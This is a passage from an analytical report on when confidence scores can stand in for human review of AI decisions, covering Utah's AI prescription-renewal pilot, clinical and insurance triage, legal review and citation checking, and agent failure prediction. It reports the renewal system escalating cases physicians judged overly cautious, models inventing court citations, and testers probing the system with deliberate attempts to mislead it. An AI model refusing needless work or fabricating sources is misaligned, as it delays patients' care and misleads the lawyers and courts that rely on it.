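| Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule | Fixed rule |
| The patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor | A person's request |
| The system finds conflicting information | The system's assessment |
| The patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug | The system's assessment |
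| Clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" | A threshold with no published scale or value |

The last trigger might use a numerical score for how complicated a patient's case is, but that would differ from an estimate of how likely the system's decision is to be right. Schedule B also provides for a language model to review every conversation for quality and safety, but does not tie its verdict to a confidence threshold.

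Medical Economics (2026) reported that the system defers to a clinician when it is "uncertain", and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) refers to escalation when the system detects clinical uncertainty. Neither explains how the system measures uncertainty, so the documented triggers are clinical rules and findings, not confidence scores.

Much of the sorting happens before any conversation starts, through a fixed list of drugs. The memorandum describes about 190 common maintenance drugs, chosen to exclude injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state removed several more before the launch on the recommendation of outside doctors and pharmacists.

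### How much a doctor reviews

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

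In the first phase, the agreement requires physician review for the first 250 patients "processed through the system", whatever drugs they take. Doctronic could choose to review more, but the agreement doesn't require it to. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as 250 patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, as did Medical Economics.

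The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. With a single count across all classes, the pilot could leave phase 1 after doctors had reviewed hundreds of requests for blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs but only a few for blood thinners, where a mistake could cause serious bleeding.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to report measures such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no thresholds at which the pilot may advance or must stop. The state has said the system must show consistent safety before phase 2 begins, which leaves officials to decide what is safe enough after seeing the results.

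### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations. For every 100 requests, that gives:

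| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) | 72 |
| System escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 (judged it overly cautious) | 28 |
| Total | 84.8 | 15.2 | 100 |

If the physicians were right, the system sorted requests much better than chance. About 26 of every 100 requests needed a doctor's attention or more information, and the system escalated 19 of those, or 75%. Escalating 28 of every 100 requests at random would have caught only 28% of the requests that needed it. The system recommended renewal for the other quarter, about 6.5 requests.

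Overly cautious escalations are a smaller safety concern, although they take up doctors' time and may delay a patient's medicine. The state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare for *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. At best, this would raise coverage from 72% to about 81%. To do that, the system would have to distinguish the 8.7% of requests it escalated unnecessarily from the 19.3% that doctors agreed needed escalation, and so far it has treated both groups alike. If a looser rule couldn't separate them, about two of every three newly approved requests would be ones that needed a doctor.

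### What the 97% figure means

The state's data also include a more favourable figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians thought appropriate on the information the system had gathered. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information before a renewal, and usually disagreed with the first. Every 100 requests produced 72 recommendations to renew. The first physician approved 65.5 of these, the second approved about 4.3 more, and neither approved the remaining 2.2 or so.

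This procedure can only raise the approval rate, because a second physician reviewed the first one's objections but not the approvals. Suppose two careless reviewers each objected to 9% of renewals at random. Both would object to only 0.81% of cases (0.09 × 0.09), so at least one would approve 99.2%, whatever the quality of the renewals. In Utah, the second physician upheld about a third of the first one's objections, far more than the 9% expected by chance, so some of the objections probably reflected real problems with the requests.

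Without review, between 3% and 9% of automatic renewals would therefore have gone out when a physician wanted more information, depending on whether the second opinion or the first is right. That is 22 to 65 renewals per 1,000 requests. Many might have been harmless, because a missing laboratory result may turn out to be normal. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to an update about three months into the pilot on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

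If 9% of recommended renewals should wait, a doctor reads about 11 to find one of them, or about 33 if the rate is 3%. Assuming the doctors make no mistakes, checking every recommended renewal is worthwhile if the harm from wrongly issuing one is more than 11 times the burden of a review at the first rate, or 33 times at the second. A clinic that puts this ratio at 50, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.98, would keep reviewing them all at either rate.

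### How far to trust these results

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Under the agreement, it may be fewer than 250 patients, because the pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, though the state could also have kept it in that phase for longer. If there were 250 requests, with 180 recommended for renewal, the 9% disagreement rate would have a 95% range of about 6% to 14%. Even 180 renewals without an error could only show that the error rate was below about 1.7%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take 299 cases without an error.

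The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged requests after the system made its recommendation. Automation bias may have led them to agree more often than if they had decided first. The state has started an independent review. Undated slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. Establishing this would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary requests separately. The published second reviews don't allow that comparison, because they cover only renewals that a first doctor had already questioned.

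A more basic limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the system and the reviewer could both approve a renewal they would have refused with the full record. The *Policy Memorandum* acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It adds that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

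In its defence, the state argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and telehealth services that renew drugs for patients whose records they don't have. Most states also let pharmacists give emergency refills without reaching the prescriber. This is a fair reason to compare the system with actual practice rather than with an ideal doctor. But the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renewed the usual way, so its results can't show which route leads to more mistakes.

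The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by the three-month update. Until then, a licensed clinician had to authorise every renewal, so the record reflects the system and the clinicians together. Outside testers found potential weaknesses in how the system handles deliberate attempts to mislead it, according to the same update. The office judged that safeguards greatly limit the risk to ordinary users.

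### The medical board's objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main clinical argument was that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. It warned that a patient who keeps renewing without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

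The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, that the system asks about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to help review the data. Physician approval is a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't address the board's objection to later phases, when no doctor would see a renewal before the patient received the drug.

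Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May 21 record that the members present voted unanimously to ratify it and to hold a joint meeting with the AI office. The chair, Alan Smith, warned at the May 21 meeting about patients who leave out part of their medical history, whether or not they mean to. The consumer group Public Citizen backed the call for suspension in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). The American College of Physicians opposed autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

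By then the state had proposed stricter rules for some drugs. In the *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, it recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the system would have to ask about bleeding, symptoms of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send the request to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any question. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. The office also wanted Doctronic to drop a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

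These proposals add fixed rules where an error would do the most harm. Such rules are easy to audit, since an inspector can check whether every patient who reported bleeding reached a doctor. They still depend on patients answering honestly and completely, so the requirement for laboratory results may matter more than the extra questions. The office did not make access to health records compulsory for all patients, arguing that this would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who might benefit most from the service. It preferred that Doctronic recommend sharing the records, or offer a free telehealth visit, and note why patients declined.

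### Where Utah's pilots stand now

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. About a month later, the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the AI office and the medical board had set up a joint working group. The agreement's original 12-month term ran until October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Whether the system also needs federal approval is disputed. Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the reporter whether they had approached the Food and Drug Administration.

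Utah's later agreements have more explicit limits. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a renewal pilot with Legion in which patients with suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or a pregnancy go straight to a clinician. Legion must also reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement rate for recommended renewals was 91% or 97%, depending on how agreement is counted, and either figure would miss the first threshold. Its rate across all requests, including escalations, was about 85%. The pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently, but a threshold set in advance at least provides a standard that a system can fail to meet.

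In October the state announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. As in Doctronic's pilot, prescribers will at first review August AI's refills before patients get them, and in later phases only afterwards. The acne pilot goes beyond renewals by letting the system prescribe certain drugs. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, and that outside evaluators will help with oversight.

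If any of these systems reaches a phase like Doctronic's third, the choice of cases to review will matter a lot. Suppose a system issues 1,000 renewals a month and 30 of them should have waited. A random review of 5% would find about one or two of the 30, and a random review of 10% would find about three, all after the renewals had gone out. Over a year, this may be enough to estimate an error rate, but it would protect few of the affected patients.

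### A system that interrupts the clinician

AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health developed with OpenAI for its clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, instead leaves every patient and every final decision with a clinician. A language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and looks for mistakes. It shows green if it finds no concerns, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician may choose to read, and red for a serious one that the clinician must view before continuing.

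The colour depends on how serious the suspected error is, not on a stated probability that the model is right. This suits a tool whose main drawback is that it interrupts clinicians, who may start to ignore warnings if they get too many about trivial faults. If the tool misses an error, the patient still gets ordinary care, whereas a mistake by an autonomous renewal system can go straight to the pharmacy.

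*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of a random sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

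Patients in the AI group had fewer errors in their records but weren't clearly healthier. At follow-up, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The raters judged written notes, so the tool may have improved the documentation of some visits more than the care. Penda and the health organisation PATH planned a randomised trial to measure the tool's effect on patients' outcomes.

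AI Consult has stronger evidence of benefit than the Utah pilot because the AI Consult study compared clinicians with and without the tool. The study doesn't show that the same model could safely decide which patients need no clinician. A warning system is useful if it catches some of the errors clinicians would otherwise make, but a system that acts alone has to be right in nearly all the cases it doesn't send to a clinician.

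### Laws that treat approvals and denials differently

Health insurers also use software to sort cases, and some US states now require a clinician to review certain ones. Under Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to make such denials. Neither law requires a clinician to review approvals, so an insurer may let software approve claims by itself.

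This is a fixed rule that depends on whether the decision is an approval or a denial. A clinician must review a denial even if the software's confidence in it is 0.99, while an approval can go through at 0.60. The cost formula helps explain why. A wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, and the insurer can decide how much loss to accept. But a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, and an insurer choosing its own threshold might give that harm too little weight.

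A required review protects patients only if the clinician examines the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Arizona's requirement of an individual review addresses this practice. But to know whether insurers comply, a regulator would need records of how long reviews take and how often they change the outcome.

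Utah's plan for prescription renewals is set up the same way. The software's approvals will eventually go through without prior review, and doubtful requests go to a doctor. But the risks are different, because approving a renewal can keep a patient on a drug that a doctor would have stopped, while approving an insurance claim gives the patient access to care that a clinician has already recommended.

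## Which legal tasks can be sorted by confidence, and which must always be checked?

Lawyers use language models to sort documents and clauses, predict court decisions, and draft text that cites statutes and earlier judgments. Confidence scores help most with sorting, because a firm can read a random sample of what the system set aside and estimate how much it missed. They help least with citations, because a lawyer must look up each one before relying on it in court, whatever its score, and this takes only a minute or so.

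### Ranking documents for discovery

In discovery, the parties to a lawsuit give each other the documents relevant to the dispute. Searches often produce more documents than lawyers can read in the time allowed. Clayton Utz's *AI implementation 03* describes a Queensland Supreme Court case in which the law firm had to assess 34,000 documents against ten issues before a court deadline.

Lawyers can read fewer documents if software ranks them by their estimated probability of being relevant. The lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from those labels to score the rest. A language model can also score the documents from a written description of the issues. The lawyers read from the highest score down, stop when relevant documents become rare, and then read a random sample of the lower-scoring documents that remain.

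Suppose they have found 7,200 relevant documents and left 80,000 unread. They read a random 1,500 of the unread documents and find 15 relevant ones, which is 1%. If the whole pile is like the sample, it contains about 800 relevant documents. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the lawyers found, is then

recall = 7,200 / (7,200 + 800) = 90%

The estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends on only 15 documents. Another sample of the same size might easily have contained 10 or 20 such documents.

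| Unread documents sampled | Relevant ones found | Estimated number missed (95% range) | Recall (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15 | 800 (450 to 1,300) | 90% (84.6% to 94.1%) |
| 6,000 | 60 | 800 (610 to 1,030) | 90% (87.5% to 92.2%) |

Reading four times as many documents roughly halves the uncertainty but doesn't correct for mistakes by the people who read the sample. If they overlook one relevant document in five, the pile contains about 1,000 relevant documents, not 800, and recall is 88%.

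This method needs discrimination but not calibration, because the sample directly measures what the ranking missed. If 1% of the sampled documents are relevant, someone would have to read about 100 more documents to find each additional relevant one. However, the sample estimates only how many relevant documents were missed, and one of those 800 could be the email that decides the case.

### Finding clauses in contracts

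A single missed clause can matter more in a contract review. When one company is buying another, an unusual liability in any of the seller's contracts may change the price. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on such reviews. The models read 102 commercial contracts and answered 4,128 questions about 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms and licences. For each question, they had to quote the relevant passage or reply that there was no related clause. About 70% of the questions had no relevant clause.

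The best F1 scores were 0.644 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.641 for GPT-4.1, under strict grading that counted a quotation as a miss if it left out part of the marked passage. The most dangerous mistake is a wrong answer of "no related clause", because a lawyer who trusts it has no passage to read. GPT-4.1 made this mistake on 7.1% of the questions that did have a clause, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview on 1.1%, and a compressed version of the open model Qwen3 8B on 30.6%.

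The cases can be sorted by type of answer, even though the benchmark doesn't measure confidence. Liu and colleagues also report F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every clause. If both scores pool all the questions, they imply roughly these results per 1,000 questions.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "no related clause", correctly | 558 | 360 |
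| Model answers "no related clause", wrongly | 21 | 3 |
| Share of these answers that are wrong | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Model quotes a passage where no clause exists | 142 | 340 |

A firm could therefore accept every "no related clause" answer and have lawyers check only the quoted passages. With GPT-4.1, 58% of the questions would need no review, but 3.7% of the accepted answers would be wrong, or about 88 missed clauses across the 102 contracts. With Gemini, only 36% of the questions would need no review, but fewer than 1% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Gemini had the lower F1 score (0.497), so a firm that chose by F1 would have picked GPT-4.1, which misses more clauses. Lawyers checking GPT-4.1's quotations would have to open the contract, because it quoted only part of the right passage, or the wrong one, for roughly a quarter of the clauses.

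These models date from mid-2025 and now have successors. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten newer open models that a firm or a government inspectorate can run on its own computers, so confidential documents stay in-house. For each of 123 contracts, the models decided whether the contract supported, contradicted or didn't address each of 17 standard statements. The best model, Gemma-4 26B, got 81.2% right without any training on the task, while an older and much smaller model trained on it got 86.9%.

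At 81.2% accuracy, almost 400 of the 2,091 answers are wrong, so a firm would want a score that identifies them. Baratov and colleagues tested whether the token probability of a model's final label was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They ran each model three times and reported a rank correlation, which converts directly to AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| | Accuracy | AUROC, statement supported | AUROC, contradicted | AUROC, not mentioned |
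|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 68.8% | 0.75–0.77 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.6% | 0.65–0.67 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 81.2% | 0.42–0.51 | 0.47–0.73 | 0.59–0.91 |

Only the two small Gemma models passed the significance test for all three labels in every run. The most accurate model did not pass it consistently for any label. Its results varied widely between runs, so the test may have had too few usable answers to detect a real difference.

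The failure may be partly due to the models writing a short explanation before the label. By then the label may follow almost automatically from the explanation, even if the explanation is wrong. When the researchers used the probabilities of the whole response, Gemma-4 26B's AUROC for supported statements rose to between 0.76 and 0.82, but Gemma-4 E2B's fell below chance, to about 0.41. A firm would therefore have to test each score on its own model. The AUROCs were also calculated within groups that share the same correct label, so they don't show how well the scores would rank a mixed set of new answers. The study didn't measure calibration.

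### Predicting how a court will decide

A law firm could use a model's confidence in its predictions of case outcomes to take on the clear cases quickly and give the doubtful ones to a senior lawyer. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe *The Craft of Selective Prediction* as the first systematic study of this idea in law. They used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and their models predicted from the facts of each case which of 14 articles of the human rights convention the court had found violated.

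Santosh and colleagues compared 80 combinations of model, training method and confidence score, using small text classifiers rather than modern language models. The best confidence scores came from running the same classifier many times with random parts of its network switched off and measuring how much the answers varied, which works much like repeated sampling. The larger version of one model was more accurate, but its confidence scores were less useful on the two harder versions of the task. The researchers call this overconfidence, although they measured how well the scores rank cases, not whether the scores are calibrated.

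They also point out that the facts in the data come from the court's own judgments, and the court often doesn't finalise that text until it knows the outcome. A model may therefore pick up hints about the outcome from how the court describes the facts. A lawyer with a new case has only the client's account and some documents, so a confidence threshold chosen on published judgments may not work for that case.

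In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested newer models on cases from the same court. Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, examined a popular proposal to combine several mathematical methods for weighing evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read 200 cases, half of them violations, and rated how strongly each paragraph of the facts pointed to a violation. Formulas then combined the ratings into one probability for the case.

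The combination did not improve the predictions. GPT-5.5's own estimate for the whole case had an AUROC of 0.851, which fell to 0.783 with the formulas. A simple program that counted words and averaged its paragraph scores reached 0.837. Calibration got much worse, with the ECE rising from 0.158 to 0.457 for Claude and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5.

In one such case, the domestic courts had rejected a man's paternity claim as too late, and the European court found a violation. Claude rated the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. The main formula started from the share of violations in the training cases, 89.8%, and treated any paragraph rated below 0.898 as evidence against a violation. Five of the nine ratings were at or below 0.81, and multiplying their effects together brought the probability of a violation down to 0.12. Claude had apparently used 0.5 as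 its neutral point, so the formula counted mild support for a violation as evidence against one.

Saka argues that the combination is still useful for choosing which cases to send to a person. With the most harmful formula removed, it let fewer errors through than the language models alone. But it also decided far fewer cases, and its error rate on those cases did not show the same advantage.

| | Claude alone | Claude, combined | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5, combined |
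|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided without a person | 50.6% | 21.5% | 59.3% | 21.6% |
| Errors let through, as a share of all cases | 7.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Errors among the cases decided (selective risk) | 14% | 22% | 12% | 20% |

The combined system was safer only in that it decided fewer cases by itself. Among those, it was wrong more often than the plain language model.

A later version did better. Saka recalibrated the scores and set separate thresholds for "violation" and "no violation", using half of 1,000 cases to set the thresholds and the other half to check them. With a 95% accuracy target, the system decided 14% of the cases and got 96.8% of those right. The language models had been run on only 200 cases, so this result must come from the word-counting program.

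The 96.8% accuracy is also less impressive because 89.8% of the 1,000 cases were violations. Answering "violation" for 140 cases picked at random would produce about 14 errors. Saka's system made four or five, but lawyers would still have to read the other 86% of cases. For predictions of "no violation", the error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of the random divisions of the data, because there were too few such cases to set a reliable threshold. The accuracy target would be most useful for these predictions, because a firm that used the system to turn away weak claims would rely on them.

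### Fabricated citations

A lawyer may not learn that a prediction was wrong until the court rules. An invented citation is easier to find, because anyone can search for the case. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked language models of the time specific questions about random US federal court cases. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, and the models tended to be overconfident. Those models are out of date, but lawyers still cite invented cases in court filings.

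The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material. In 2026, The Small Firm Brief, a newsletter for small law firms, reported that it had more than 1,400 entries worldwide. The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI, and it leaves out inventions that no one noticed. In October 2025, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 US cases from the database and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms.

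Large firms make the same mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a US bankruptcy judge for invented citations, according to AEI's *A ceaseless struggle*. In England, Pinsent Masons misled the High Court with AI search results and reported itself to the regulator, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*.

The cost threshold shows why a score is a poor substitute for a search. In one Oregon case that The Small Firm Brief describes, two lawyers filed briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight false quotations. The episode cost them more than $110,000, and the court dismissed their clients' claims. Suppose that looking up a citation takes $5 of somebody's time. If one invented case costs $110,000, a lawyer should skip the search only when the confidence is at least

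1 − 5 / 110,000 = 0.99995

Even if an invented case costs only $5,000, the threshold is 0.999, and a firm would need to grade about 3,000 citations without finding an error to show that its score is that reliable. Looking the citations up would be cheaper. The risk of an error also grows with the number of citations in a document. If a document has 20 citations, each with a 99% chance of being real, and the errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of containing at least one invented case.

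Searching a legal database also gives better evidence than the model's confidence, because the database is a separate record of what courts have decided. The model's confidence comes from the same training that produced the citation, so it may be high for a case name that merely sounds right. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has told them not to trust AI to "judge its own accuracy".

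Software can do most of this search. It can confirm that a case exists and that a quotation appears in the judgment. It can't so easily determine whether the case supports the argument or whether a later court has overruled it, so somebody with legal training has to read the relevant part of the judgment. A confidence score could help that reader decide where to start, but it doesn't justify leaving some citations unread.

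### What lawyers must verify

Professional guidance makes a similar distinction between sorting and citing. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, advises that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all, provided the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. But if a document is going to a court, the lawyer must review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

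The exception for contracts resembles the test an operator runs on graded cases to choose a threshold, but the opinion gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. A lawyer who reads 20 summaries and finds them all accurate has shown only that the error rate is probably below about 14%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the lawyer would have to read 299 summaries and find them all accurate.

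The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a formal warning issued to English solicitors in August, requires them to be sure that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 judgment summarised in the notice, the High Court wrote that courts should usually refer lawyers who file false citations to their regulator. The notice warns that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence. Supervisors may also be in breach if they fail to check a junior colleague's work adequately. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026).

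American judges have imposed heavier penalties. White & Case's *Verify, guide, train* (2026) lists fines, referrals to the bar, loss of permission to appear in a particular court, and sanctions that decide the case against the lawyer's client. Under these rules, lawyers must verify every citation, even one with a high confidence score.

### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, a law firm in England, shows how these rules apply to a service that depends on AI. It helps people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The user uploads an invoice and any contract, and the system checks whether there is a valid claim, drafts letters to the debtor and, if necessary, prepares the court documents. The SRA authorised it in May 2025 as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law*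 that a second, LawFairy, which handles immigration questions, followed in February 2026.

When the SRA announced the authorisation, it described several safeguards, none of which depends on a confidence score. The system can't propose case law, it needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors are responsible for all its output and for anything that goes wrong. The regulator also expected "greater oversight" of claims during the launch.

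The ban on case law removes the task in which the system is most likely to make things up, much as Utah's list of permitted drugs excluded some of the riskiest prescriptions. The client's approval is a weaker protection. A client can see that the letter gives the wrong amount, but probably won't notice that the system has misunderstood a legal deadline, so a solicitor needs to check for that kind of mistake.

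Philip Young, the firm's founder and an experienced litigator, told Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he was reading every document the system generated for live claims. He planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in their quality. The published accounts don't explain how he would measure a document's risk. In a later Legal Futures report, *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young said a qualified solicitor still checked each document before it went out. He was doing this himself and intended to hire more solicitors if there were too many documents for one person.

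By mid-2026, clients had started more than 600 claims, according to Slaughter and May, and one had won £7,000 at trial. A barrister argued the case in court, but Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reported that no lawyer had handled the work before the trial. That seems to contradict Young's account of a solicitor checking every document, unless the system did the drafting and a solicitor only approved the results. Neither Slaughter and May nor Legal Cheek mentions whether a solicitor still checked every document.

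Six hundred claims in just over a year is about eleven a week, few enough for one person to check, but Garfield's fees cover very little checking time. It charged £7.50 for a letter before action, the formal demand that precedes a claim. In a televised comparison that Legal Futures describes, another firm charged £225 an hour for a trainee solicitor. At that rate, £7.50 pays for two minutes of reading, and the £2 fee for a first reminder pays for about half a minute. A much larger service would therefore have a strong reason to stop checking every letter.

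English rules may allow that for some documents. The SRA's *Effective supervision guidance* tells supervisors to know the matters their staff are working on, to monitor "a meaningful sample" of the work, or both, depending on the risk. This passage is about supervising people, so it doesn't settle what the regulator would accept for an AI system. The warning notice of August 2026 calls for a proportionate, risk-based approach to AI, but reminds lawyers that the courts expect them to verify everything in a legal submission.

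In the most plausible arrangement, a solicitor would review a sample of the routine letters and every court document. By Young's figures, 70% to 80% of letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution without a claim, and debtors defend only about 2% to 5% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the solicitor would read every document in the 20 to 50 defended ones and the claim forms in any others that reach court, and sample the rest. Young has proposed automatic checks of the early letters for accuracy and completeness, in addition to human oversight. Sampling letters after they go out, as in the last phase of Utah's plan for prescriptions, would measure mistakes without preventing them.

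Reviewers would also need to look for what a document leaves out, because they would miss omissions if they only checked that each sentence was correct. In the televised comparison, Garfield and the trainee each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120 including tax, while the trainee took four hours and cost £1,080. The trainee's supervisor compared the two without knowing who had written which, and preferred the trainee's because it included more information. The supervisor thought a judge reading Garfield's version would have to ask "quite a few questions". This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often such omissions happen.

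## Can an agent tell that it is going to fail?

A model reviewing a contract clause can give one confidence score, and a lawyer can check its answer against the contract. An agent buying a train ticket may take 20 steps, and its confidence could refer to either the next step or the whole task. An operator deciding whether to let the agent continue needs the probability that the traveller will end up with the right ticket. Researchers have taught agents to recognise tasks they are likely to fail, but have found little evidence that agents can tell when they are failing at a task they sometimes complete.

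The probability that a step is correct can be a poor predictor of whether the agent will complete its task. An agent buying a train ticket may take every step correctly and still fail because someone else has bought the last seat. It may also open the wrong page, notice the mistake and still buy the right ticket.

Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty for agents. Two also affect single answers, namely an ambiguous request and a missing fact that the model needs. The other three come from working in steps. A tool may return wrong or outdated data, an early mistake may carry into later steps, and an agent may adopt a false claim from another agent. A single low score doesn't show which source is responsible, although they call for different responses. Asking the traveller a question resolves an ambiguous request, but it doesn't help if the website is showing yesterday's seats.

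### Why step scores don't simply multiply

Multiplying the scores for a task's steps, the obvious way to score the whole task, can give the wrong result even when each step's score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the task has a 50% chance of success because the steps succeed or fail together. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the step scores are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task always fails.

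For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the result is 0.81 with no correlation and 0.855 with a correlation of 0.5. The possible error grows with the number of steps. With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product is 0.36, but the true chance that all 20 succeed could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

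Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Steps tended to succeed or fail together, so after the first few steps, multiplying the actual success rates underestimated the chance of an error-free run. Overconfident step scores would raise the product, and an operator who sees only the product can't tell which error is larger. Multiplying also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true if the agent can go back and try again.

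### Training an agent on how its tasks end

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to predict the outcome of the whole task directly. A long task can usually be completed in many ways, so it is often unclear whether a single step is correct, but the final outcome is clear. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three simulated environments: ALFWorld, the text adventure games of TextWorld, and an online shop called WebShop.

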